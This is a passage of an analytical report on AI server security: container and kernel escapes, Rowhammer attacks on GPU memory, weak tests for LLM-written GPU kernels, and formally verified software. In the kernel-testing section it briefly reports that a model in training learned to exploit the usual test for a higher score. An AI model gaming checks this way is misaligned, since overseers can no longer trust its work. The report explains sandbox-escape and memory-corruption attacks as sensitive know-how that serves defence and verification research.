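In July 2025 Wiz disclosed another flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, also rated 9.0. This time the toolkit mishandled hooks, small programs that run while a container starts, which let a malicious container gain full administrator rights on the host. Wiz called the flaw a systemic risk because many AI services at all the major cloud providers depend on the toolkit. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that Wiz researchers had already demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin and earned $30,000 for it.

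On a shared GPU server, an escape of this kind also breaks secrecy and integrity, because the host's administrators can read and change other customers' data. The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA's warning that an attacker could use CVE-2025-23266 to tamper with data and disclose information. A sandbox without a GPU doesn't need the toolkit, which is a strong practical reason to run a model's programs on separate machines.

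OpenShell, sandbox software that NVIDIA built specifically for containment, has had the same problem. In August 2026 the company fixed a flaw that let a program escape from the sandbox. The flaw was rated 9.9, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

### Old flaws in the Linux kernel

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a flaw in how Linux sets up network connections. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model used the flaw to run code remotely on Linux servers, without any action by a user. The flaw had been in Linux since version 4.4, released in January 2016.

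Kernel developers applied a fix on October 5, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic раскрыла критическую уязвимость в ядре Linux с root-эксплоитом* (2026). The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that the Linux distributions Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still had not released a corrected kernel on October 29. Servers can therefore remain exposed for weeks after developers fix a flaw.

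Anthropic's attack works only on servers where a program accepts connections through multipath TCP, which uses several network paths at once. Programs must request this feature, but the Go programming language's standard library has requested it by default since February 2025. A developer could therefore have exposed a ten-year-old fault in the operating-system kernel just by upgrading Go. Neither a review of the program's own code nor a list of kernel features would have shown the danger by itself.

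Other Linux flaws have lasted even longer. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) describes one from 2003 in the kernel's support for network file storage. The code was open source and very widely used, but the flaw went unnoticed for two decades until the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini found it with Claude Code.

A flaw in the Linux kernel has also broken the isolation of sandboxes in production. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs customers' code in virtual machines that should not be able to read the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw let a virtual machine read host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes. Researchers also used it to run code on the host, but only in laboratory tests. Virtual machines isolate code more strongly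 than containers do, but they still depend on privileged code in the host, and one flaw in that code was enough to expose the host's memory.

A systematic search suggests that such flaws are not rare. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that searches Linux for flaws that let an ordinary program gain administrator rights. It reported that one run confirmed 948 of them and wrote a patch for each, for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The true number must have been higher, because OpenAI also found that stronger models discover more.

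This count is better evidence than a CVE total because a single procedure produced it, so it depends less on which parts of Linux researchers chose to study. It doesn't show how many of the 948 flaws are present on a typical AI server, which uses only a small part of Linux. But ordinary containers on a machine all share its kernel, so any flaw of this type that a contained program can reach is a possible way out of the container. The GPU driver runs inside the same kernel, and Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in the driver in a single bulletin on September 30, 2026.

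### Memory errors that an attacker can cause

Correct software still gives wrong answers if the chip beneath it returns wrong data. When this happens without any error message, engineers call it silent data corruption. A single wrong bit in a model's weights can do great damage because of the way GPUs store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, the value of an ordinary number is

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024),

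where e is a 5-bit exponent and m a 10-bit fraction. The highest bit of e is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes a way to cause errors of this kind deliberately. It uses Rowhammer, an attack already known from ordinary computer memory. A program accesses some rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and flips bits there. The attacker never writes to that row and needs no permission to access it. The researchers tested four memory banks on an NVIDIA A6000, a popular workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, and flipped eight bits. Across five image-recognition models, a single flipped bit cut accuracy by 56% to 80%.

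The attack requires the attacker's program to share the GPU with the victim's and error correction to be off. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can repair small errors, but it reduces speed and usable memory. Lin and colleagues point out that Amazon and Google let cloud customers turn it off. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in January 2025, and that July NVIDIA advised its customers to turn error correction on.

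This advice held for about a year. *GPUThor* (2026) reviews four earlier attacks on GPU memory, one of which took control of the whole system by altering the GPU's page tables (the records of which program may use which memory). Error correction was enough to stop all four, because none flipped more than tens of bits per bank. GPUThor, a new attack by the University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer, flips far more. On an RTX A5000 with error correction off, the group counted 377,552 flipped bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

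With so many flipped bits, several sometimes fall in the same small block of memory, which can defeat error correction. The error-correcting code on these GPUs treats only certain bit patterns as valid, and any two of them differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the hardware finds the nearest valid pattern and restores it. After two flips, the pattern can be equally far from several valid ones, so the hardware reports an error it cannot repair. After three flips, the pattern may be only one bit away from a different valid one, in which case the hardware changes the block to the wrong value and reports nothing.

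The researchers attacked one memory bank of an A6000 for a day with error correction on. They recorded 11 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one silent corruption. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset, so the operator of a well-monitored server would probably notice the attack. One silent corruption is too few to estimate the rate reliably. If such corruptions occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one every 40 days to between five and six a day.

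GPUThor also breaks containment. The researchers used it to gain administrator rights on the host machine from an ordinary GPU program, which is one more reason not to give a sandbox a GPU. Cards already in use have no simple fix. The researchers advise owners not to share a GPU between customers, to restrict untrusted GPU programs and to watch the error counters.

The four cards tested all use GDDR6 memory. Server GPUs such as the H100 use HBM instead, so the attack may not work on them. The results also don't show how often silent data corruption occurs in ordinary training runs, where errors come from causes such as defective or ageing chips rather than an attack.

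### GPU kernels that passed their tests

Measuring how often a layer is faulty requires running the same checks on a defined set of programs. One audit has done this for GPU kernels written by language models. Developers increasingly use these models to write faster replacements for standard kernels, and a replacement that computes something slightly different breaks integrity.

Benchmarks for such GPU kernels usually rely on one simple test. It runs the new GPU kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and compares each output x with the output y of a trusted version. The test passes if

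|x − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |y|.

The test has to allow some error, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different rounding errors. But it allows so much that a GPU kernel returning only zeros will pass if the correct outputs are all smaller than 0.01. The test also doesn't cover other input sizes or unusual values.

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, applied stricter checks to Dr. Kernel, a public research collection. They started with 3,134 GPU kernels for common operations such as matrix multiplication and attention. They kept those with a recorded speed relative to the original, whether faster or slower, and took this to mean that the collection's own tests had accepted the kernel. After removing cases that the stricter checks could not handle or that had failed because of software incompatibility, they had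 2,638.

Ten checks applied to these GPU kernels. Among other things, they test different input sizes, very large and very small values, lower-precision number formats, and whether five runs on the same input give identical results. Some allow a tolerance that Shah and Shrestha derived from how rounding errors accumulate. Others are exact, so an overly strict tolerance cannot cause a failure.

One of the exact checks accounts for most of the headline result. It feeds in infinities and NaN ("not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0) and requires them to appear in the output wherever they do in the trusted version. The table shows the results with and without this check. The exact failures also include GPU kernels that crashed and kernels that returned the same memory for different calls, so a new result overwrote the old one.

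| Result among 2,638 accepted GPU kernels | With the NaN and infinity check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact failure | 1,043 (39.5%) | 229 (8.7%) |
| Any failure | 1,639 (62.1%) | 1,132 (42.9%) |

Whether 39.5% or 8.7% is the better figure depends on how the GPU kernels are used. During training, a NaN is a warning that the calculation has gone wrong, and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number lets the run continue with corrupted weights. On a server that runs a finished model, NaNs should rarely occur, and many of these kernels might never give a wrong answer. Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel was supposed to be an exact substitute for a PyTorch module, so any change in behaviour counts as a fault. That standard is fair for a component that others will reuse without reading, but it measures departures from a specification rather than wrong answers in service.

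Some of the faults outside this check are serious. The usual benchmark test accepted a GPU kernel for matrix multiplication that was recorded as four times faster than the original because it returned the same memory on every call. The test also accepted a kernel for a routine rescaling step that turned an ordinary input of one million into NaN.

Shah and Shrestha also ran the usual test on all 2,638 GPU kernels. It accepted 2,472, of which 1,487 failed at least one of the stricter checks. Only 14 kernels failed the usual test but passed the stricter checks. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers did not help much, since 1,263 kernels still passed the usual test and failed the stricter checks.

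The stricter checks might reject good code. Shah and Shrestha ran them on seven of their own GPU kernels, and all seven passed. But they had used six of these to set the tolerances, and one of the six passed only after they fixed a missing input check that the test exposed. Their hand tracing of 31 disputed cases is more informative. They judged 16 broken outright, 8 faulty only under a strict enough tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the audit. They had drawn this sample before removing unsuitable cases, which explains one of the 7. "Any failure" is a much broader category than "broken", so 62.1% should not be read as the share of GPU kernels that give wrong answers.

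Shah and Shrestha got a milder result from a different collection. They checked 213 GPU kernels from an archive that Sakana AI had produced with its own system. After they set aside failures in lower-precision formats, which these kernels were never meant to support, 43 (20.2%) still failed. Most of these could not handle a different input size, and only one gave wrong values in the main numerical check. The rate of faults therefore varies widely with the system that wrote the code. Neither collection is a sample of what AI companies run in production, and companies may test those kernels much more thoroughly.

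The share of faulty GPU kernels among those accepted depends on the writer as well as the test. Let c be the share of correct GPU kernels among all those that a model writes, and d the share of wrong ones that the test catches. If the test never rejects a correct one, the share of accepted GPU kernels that are wrong is

(1 − c)(1 − d) / [c + (1 − c)(1 − d)].

Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment with planted faults in which testing caught 73.2% of the faulty versions before the experimenters adjusted the tolerance for each operation, and 82.4% afterwards. At the 73.2% detection rate, if a model writes correct GPU kernels half the time, 21% of the kernels that pass testing are wrong. If it writes correct kernels only a fifth of the time, 52% of those that pass are wrong. Letting the model retry until a kernel passes doesn't improve these figures, because each new attempt gives a wrong kernel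 another chance to pass.

Other research groups have found the same weakness. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports GPU kernels that are incorrect but score as correct. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) cites evidence that a model in training learned to exploit the usual test for a higher score. When a model does this, the formula above is too optimistic, because the wrong kernels are no longer random mistakes and the test will catch fewer of them.

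Better tests can catch some of these failures. *RESOLVE* (2026) describes a system that runs each GPU kernel repeatedly and compares all of memory after each run, not only the output. This can expose a kernel that returns the right answer but also overwrites data elsewhere, which on a shared server might belong to another user. The system chooses inputs from ten families, including values at the limits of a number format and inputs that trigger rarely used branches. The tests still cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

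## Systems software that has been proved correct

A proof covers every input, including those that no tester thought of. Engineers have completed proofs for several kinds of program that an AI server relies on, including operating-system kernels, part of a hypervisor, compilers and cryptographic routines. The verified kernels have at most about 12,000 lines of code each. Every proof also depends on assumptions that limit how far it applies to a real machine.

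### seL4

Klein and colleagues finished their proof of the seL4 microkernel on July 29, 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The microkernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly (Lin 2026, *Paper Notes*). The proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for each line of C. The work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years (Heiser 2026, *seL4*). Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years in total because they also had to build reusable proof tools and libraries.

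A program can follow a bad specification perfectly, so the team later proved that seL4's specification has three security properties. Without authorisation, an application cannot read another's data, change it, or interfere with another's access to resources. These guarantees also hold for the C code because the code follows the specification.

The strength of seL4's guarantee depends on the processor. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (microkerneldude, 2021) announced that the proofs for 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, extend to the compiled program. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft completed the last of the security proofs in 2026. For x86-64, the Intel and AMD design in many AI servers, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists only functional correctness. Proofcraft has also proved the real-time version of seL4 correct on RISC-V, which Heiser had expected to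 happen in 2027.

None of these proofs covers seL4 running on several processor cores. Lewis (2024) explains that the single-core proof treats each call into seL4 as atomic, meaning that nothing else happens between its start and finish. With two cores, one call could change a table while another is reading it, so engineers would have to consider how more than 500 functions might interfere with one another.

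Work on a multicore proof continues. One approach is a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with its own share of the machine. At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Riverside Research presented a prototype in which one core instead runs seL4 on behalf of all the others. The team had only a preliminary idea for the proof.

The single-core limit matters for AI servers, whose processors typically have dozens of cores. In *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, Gu, Shao and colleagues show that a multicore kernel can also be verified. They describe CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel that lets several cores execute kernel code at the same time.

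Heiser says Rowhammer attacks break the proofs' assumption about hardware, so a flipped bit could defeat a proved program as easily as an unproved one. The proofs do not cover some of seL4's code, and version 17.0.0 fixed several problems in that code, including some that Anthropic had reported.

### The compiler as a trusted component

As in Nibaldi's chain, a guarantee about the running program needs one statement about the source code and another about the binary, the machine code that the compiler produces:

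behaviours(source) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(source).

Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel meets its specification, but they assumed that the compiler translates that code correctly. Compilers can mistranslate code by accident, as the XLA compiler did in 2025, when it degraded Claude's answers. Heiser points out that GCC, the compiler for seL4, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably many bugs. The C language is also ambiguous in places, so GCC may use a different interpretation of a program from the one used in the proof.

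Somebody can also make the second statement false deliberately. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source could have noticed this, so he made a second alteration, which caused the compiler to add both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself.

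Thompson then compiled the altered compiler once and deleted both alterations from its source. The source of the compiler and of the login program now showed no sign of the attack, but every compiler built with the altered one still added the secret password to the login program. He concluded that checking source code, however thoroughly, cannot protect users from this attack. The secret password would still work even if there were a valid machine-checked proof about the login program's source.

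CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, comes with a proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program specifies. Leroy (2009) reports in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* that the work took 42,000 lines of Coq, a proof tool now called Rocq, and about three person-years. In his tests, the compiled programs ran about 12% slower than GCC's at a common optimisation setting. The guarantee applies only to C programs without undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, so engineers must rule out such behaviour separately.

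CompCert reduces the problem that Thompson described but doesn't remove it. Its main proof ends at assembly language, which leaves the assembler and linker in the trusted computing base. Its developers also translate CompCert from Coq into OCaml and build it with the ordinary OCaml compiler, which could in principle insert a fault into CompCert itself.

CakeML, a compiler for a version of the language ML, avoids this last step. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014), in *CakeML*, ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof tool, which produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that this code is correct. No unverified compiler translated it, so an attacker could not use Thompson's method to hide anything in it. The theorem allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory. CakeML is hard to use on an AI server mainly because almost none of the server's software is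 written in ML.

The seL4 developers kept using GCC rather than switching to CompCert. Colias Group (2025) explains that CompCert would have made seL4 slower, and that its proof could not be combined with seL4's because the two use different logics and interpret C differently. The seL4 team instead uses its own tool to compare the compiled program with the C code as the seL4 proof interprets it. The comparison should fail if GCC introduced a fault or a secret password, but users have to trust the tool.

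### A theorem about a compiled operating-system kernel

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT proved a theorem directly about the compiled kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 processor instructions. AI agents used the researchers' framework, MachCSL, to write a proof of about 1.6 million lines in 102 days.

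The theorem is about a mathematical model of a complete computer. The model has eight RISC-V processor threads, which follow the formal definition adopted by RISC-V International, the body responsible for the design. This definition breaks each instruction into smaller steps, such as fetching it, translating its memory addresses and checking for interrupts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, serial ports, an interrupt controller, a disk controller and a power switch. Any of these parts can take the next step at any time, and the power can fail between any two steps.

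Let K be the bytes of the compiled kernel and D the bytes of the disk's initial contents. The theorem then has the form

(every power-on loads K, and the disk starts as D) ⇒ behaviours(computer) ⊆ allowed behaviours.

For example, if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program. This holds no matter how the eight threads interleave. The guarantee also covers files that survive a power failure and several small programs that come with xv6.

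The theorem also covers a simple sandbox in which a user can run an unverified program. The program can print anything on the console, but it cannot damage the operating-system kernel or change any file, except through files that were already open when it started. After a restart, the full guarantee about the console applies again. AI companies promise similar containment, on a larger scale, for programs their models write.

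#### How the proof handles eight threads at once

When two threads both add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5, one of the additions can be lost. Each thread loads the value, adds 1 and stores the result, so if both load 5 before either stores, both store 6. There are too many possible orders of steps to check one by one, so the proof uses concurrent separation logic, in which each part of the proof owns certain pieces of memory.

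Programmers prevent this with a lock, a memory word that contains 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a thread holds it. The proof attaches a rule to the lock that must hold at every moment:

(lock = 0 and the lock owns the counter) or lock = 1.

To take the lock, a thread writes 1 into the word and reads the old value in one indivisible instruction. If the old value was 0, the thread gains ownership of the counter. If it was 1, the thread tries again. Since only the owner may read or write the counter, the proof of the addition's three instructions can leave out the other seven threads. The thread must give ownership back before it releases the lock.

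The same method applies to the disk controller, which reads and writes main memory without the processor. When xv6 asks for a block from the disk, ownership of the memory for that block passes to the controller and returns when the transfer finishes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich believe theirs is the first machine-checked proof of an operating-system kernel to include such a device running alongside the processor. seL4's proofs only make assumptions about direct memory access.

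#### How the compiler leaves the trusted computing base

Kaashoek and Zeldovich compile xv6 with GCC in the ordinary way, producing a kernel of about 41 kilobytes. A Python script copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq. The processor model decodes them as a real chip would, turning one group of bytes into "put 1 into register a4", for example. A proved rule for each kind of instruction gives its exact effect on registers and memory.

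The proof of each function applies these rules from the function's first instruction to its last. Further proofs link the functions together, beginning at the address where the processor starts when the power comes on. Rocq checks every step. The finished theorem is about the bytes, the model and the allowed behaviours, and it contains no reference to GCC or the C source. It is therefore true no matter how GCC produced the bytes. In terms of the two statements above, the researchers prove

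behaviours(binary) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

directly and never need a statement about the compiler.

Suppose somebody used Thompson's method on GCC, so that it recognised xv6 and added instructions that overwrite the kernel's memory after a secret command. The bytes in Rocq would include these instructions, so the proof would have to cover them. An instruction that writes to memory needs ownership of that memory, which the hidden code would not have, so the proof would fail even though the C source showed no sign of the attack. For the same reason, the assembler, the linker and the program that builds the disk image are also outside the trusted computing base.

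With this method, almost any change to the source moves addresses throughout the file and breaks many proofs. The researchers made 26 updates to xv6 during the project, and agents usually repaired the proofs in about half an hour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that people would have been willing to do this by hand.

#### What users of the theorem still have to trust

The trusted computing base still includes Rocq's proof checker, the Python script, the models of the processor, memory and devices, and the tool that translates the processor model into Rocq. Anyone who relies on the theorem must also understand what it states. Its definitions take 4,627 lines and the processor model another 21,212, which together exceed the source code of xv6. But many projects can share and test the same processor model, and the comparison would be much better for a larger program.

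Thompson's argument also applies to the proof checker. Rocq is a compiled program, and a corrupted compiler could build a version of it that accepts a false proof. The researchers later had an agent translate the whole project into Lean, so an attacker would have to corrupt two checkers. The translation revealed that the Lean version of the processor model computed "A and B" wrongly, because it evaluated B even when A was false.

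Mistakes in the statement of a theorem are harder to find because a proof checker cannot detect them. Late in the project, the theorem about power failures turned out to assume that the disk returned to its original contents after every restart, which made the theorem worthless. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. The model of the disk also wrongly handled requests in order, until a comparison with a widely used emulator showed that a disk may reorder them.

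The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. In one, xv6 loaded a new program into memory without clearing the processor's instruction cache, so the new program could run instructions left over from an earlier one. A proof about C code would normally miss this bug because C's semantics don't include an instruction cache.

For an AI company, the theorem's most important omission is secrecy. It does not rule out one process learning another's data, so a compiler could still add a leak that never affects the console. An operating system that hangs forever would also satisfy the theorem, since it never prints anything forbidden. The model's memory follows stricter ordering rules than RISC-V requires, so the theorem may not apply to every RISC-V chip. xv6 is also tiny, and the cut-down Linux that Shi and colleagues use has about 150 times as many lines.

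### Verified software in products that run AI

Amazon uses this kind of proof in its commercial cloud for the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust program beneath its hypervisor that controls which memory each virtual machine can reach. The hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, as The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* explains. But the engine checks every action that involves a customer's virtual machine. Amazon made it available in June 2026 on all servers with its Graviton5 processor.

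Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes how Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust whose exact meaning they defined in Isabelle. By 2026 the models and proofs had about 330,000 lines, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues. The proofs establish that the engine is functionally correct and that no virtual machine can change another's private data. They also establish the secrecy property that the xv6 theorem lacks, except for information that the specification deliberately releases.

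The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", but Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a narrower scope that covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues add some other commands but list the management of PCI devices as future work. This gap is significant because PCI is the standard way to connect network cards, disks and GPUs to a server.

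The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler is correct, so Thompson's attack remains possible in principle. For now, outsiders must rely on Amazon's description, although Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, not a GPU. Amazon advertises it for AI agents, and the proofs are most relevant to containment when each agent's programs run in a separate virtual machine.

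NVIDIA uses a weaker kind of proof inside its own products. It writes some of its security firmware in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. According to a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, NVIDIA first tried the language in 2018 and now ships products that contain SPARK firmware. For every operation that could go wrong, the tools generate a condition and pass it to automatic solvers. If the program reads entry i of a list with n entries numbered from 0, for example, the condition is

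0 ≤ i < n.

Proving all the verification conditions for a SPARK program rules out buffer overflows, division by zero and similar errors. It doesn't show that the firmware correctly accepts or rejects a signature unless the programmer also specifies and proves that. Users must trust the solvers and the Ada compiler, since no small proof checker confirms the result. SPARK's use in security components also provides no evidence about the firmware that manages the GPU.

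Cryptographic routines are probably the most widely used software with proofs of functional correctness. They are short, rarely change and have exact specifications in published standards. HACL*, a library from a project led by Inria and Microsoft Research, supplies verified code to the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel. Python has included hash functions from HACL* since version 3.12, mainly as a fallback for when another library does not provide them. The proofs for Amazon's s2n-bignum library cover its machine code, so its users need not trust a compiler.

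These proofs do not cover all the software that encrypts a connection. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 let attackers read the memory of web servers that used the OpenSSL library, including passwords and private keys. The fault was in the code that handled a message of the wrong length. The encryption itself worked as intended, so a server with verified encryption routines could have the same flaw.

Researchers at Columbia University and the security company CertiK built TensorLean, a tool for verifying GPU kernels (Sutter, 2026, *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*). An engineer writes the intended calculation in Lean, and the tool tries to prove that the kernel computes it within a tolerance, always finishes, leaves other memory untouched and has no data races (errors that depend on which thread reaches memory first). It succeeded for 83 of 149 kernel instances,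 including 56 of 102 from FlashAttention, a widely used library. The other 66 led the team to 38 bugs, including two compiler errors and a data race that had not appeared in 17,760 test runs. The proofs cover PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA's closed software translates into the GPU's own instructions, so that translator remains in the trusted computing base. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) uses a similar approach, and its proofs also stop at PTX.

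### Layers with a precedent and layers without one

Other projects address device drivers, one of the software layers of an AI server. *Verified ZynqMP DMA Driver in Concurrent Separation Logic* (Stewart and Malecha, 2025) presents a proof of a driver for a device that copies data within memory. At the seL4 Summit, Michal Podhradsky of Galois described a proof for an Ethernet driver in C. His team had to reconstruct the device's behaviour from Intel's datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney warned at the same event that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and his group derives its specifications from an open-source chip design instead. Outsiders could not do this for an NVIDIA GPU because its design is secret.

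Drivers also differ in size. Heiser mentions an Ethernet driver with 569 lines, whereas the open part of NVIDIA's GPU driver has about 1.4 million. Proofs about small drivers show that engineers can verify how a driver communicates with a device, but they offer little guidance on verifying a program about 2,500 times as long.

*TorchLean: Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes the nearest equivalent to a verified framework. TorchLean defines models and works out the derivatives for training in Lean code. On a GPU, it uses PyTorch's C++ library for the calculations, and the proofs don't cover that library. For orchestration, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Anvil* that three Kubernetes controllers, programs that each manage one kind of application, eventually bring a cluster to the state its administrator requested. Kubernetes itself has no such proof.

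Amazon has also proved properties of the firmware that runs early in a server's start-up, according to Wilson (2026). Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite two research projects, CakeML and Bedrock2, that proved programs correct down to verified processors. These processors are far simpler than a server chip. They also list a small verified web application, which is the closest precedent for the gateway, and more than ten verified file systems and other storage programs, which are the closest precedents for checkpoint storage.

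The table compares these results with the layers of an AI server. "None" means that no project in this section verified that kind of software.

| Layer | Closest precedent | What remains unproved on an AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Network links | HACL*, s2n-bignum | The code that handles messages and certificates |
| Gateway | A small web application | Account checks and routing at full scale |
| Orchestration and container tools | Three Kubernetes controllers | Kubernetes and the container tools |
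| Serving engine | None | All of it |
| Python interpreter and packages | Python's HACL* hash functions | The interpreter and nearly all packages |
| Framework | TorchLean | PyTorch, including its GPU operations |
| CUDA runtime and libraries | TensorLean, for GPU kernels | The runtime and the closed libraries |
| GPU driver | Drivers for an Ethernet card and a memory-copying device | NVIDIA's driver |
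| Operating-system kernel and hypervisor | seL4, CertiKOS, xv6, Nitro Isolation Engine | Linux and most hypervisors |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA's SPARK components | The firmware that manages the GPU |
| Mainboard firmware | Amazon's early boot firmware | Most server firmware, including System Management Mode |
| Chips | Small research processors | Server processors and GPUs as a whole |
| Communication between GPUs | None | All of it |
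| Checkpoints and their storage | Verified file systems | Checkpoint loaders and storage across many machines |
| Data loading | None | The programs that decode text, images and archives |
| Compilers | CompCert, CakeML | GCC, XLA and the compilers for GPU kernels |
| Package servers | None | All of it |

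## Tests of verified software and of proof checkers

If a verified program fails, the cause should lie outside the proof, for example in neighbouring code, a wrong specification or a faulty tool. Researchers have checked this by attacking verified software with the methods they use on ordinary software. They found faults in every system they tested, but almost none in the code that the proofs cover.

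### Random tests of C compilers

Random programs are hard to use as compiler tests because nobody knows in advance what they should print. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, avoided this problem by comparing compilers with each other. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each end by printing a checksum of their variables. The researchers compiled every program with several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong.

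This works only if each program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which it may choose among several results. Csmith therefore analyses each piece of code before adding it to the program, and puts run-time checks around risky operations such as additions that might overflow.

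Over three years, the team reported 325 bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

Testing also found errors in CompCert, despite its proof that compiled code behaves as the source program specifies. In the first silent error, CompCert miscompiled a test of whether −1 is at most (1 && x). Since (1 && x) is always 0 or 1, the test should be true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. This error and five similar ones were in code that the proof did not yet cover, in the front end, which first processes the C source. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to some of this code.

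Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced instructions with an offset of −44,432, which does not fit into the 16 bits available. The model did not limit the offset, so these instructions were correct under the model. The assembler rejected them, which prevented a wrong program from running.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although every other compiler they tested had bugs in the corresponding part. They spent about six CPU-years testing the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 without finding any wrong code. This is strong evidence about optimisation, which the team designed Csmith to stress most, but weaker evidence about the rest of the compiler. Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so the front end may have had more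 bugs than the six they found.

Testing also improved unverified compilers. LLVM 1.9 mistranslated about 0.2% of a million random programs, while version 2.8 mistranslated only 0.0002%. But LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so a different test might have shown a higher error rate for version 2.8.

Regehr, who helped create Csmith, later returned to testing CompCert. He points out that confidence in the compiler requires either checking that its formal descriptions of C and the processor are correct, or testing the compiler from outside.

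NVIDIA's PTX translator, ptxas, matters more to AI and did much worse in random tests. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* reports that three days of random testing produced 40 programs that ptxas mistranslates, and that the total was about 80 a week later. Some probably share a cause, so there are fewer separate bugs, but many reduced to fairly normal-looking instruction sequences. Even a GPU kernel that TensorLean has verified could therefore give wrong answers after ptxas translates it.

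### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers store copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to program because messages can arrive late or twice and any server can crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail.

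The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The study took more than eight months, and the team searched specifically for protocol bugs but found none. Protocol bugs were common among the known bugs they examined in mature unverified systems.

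Most of the shim bugs came from simple wrong assumptions. Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in users' data, so a user could hide a second command inside the first. Verdi also discarded its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can drop or duplicate packets, and a duplicate could overwrite new data with old. Nine of the eleven shim bugs could make a server crash or hang.

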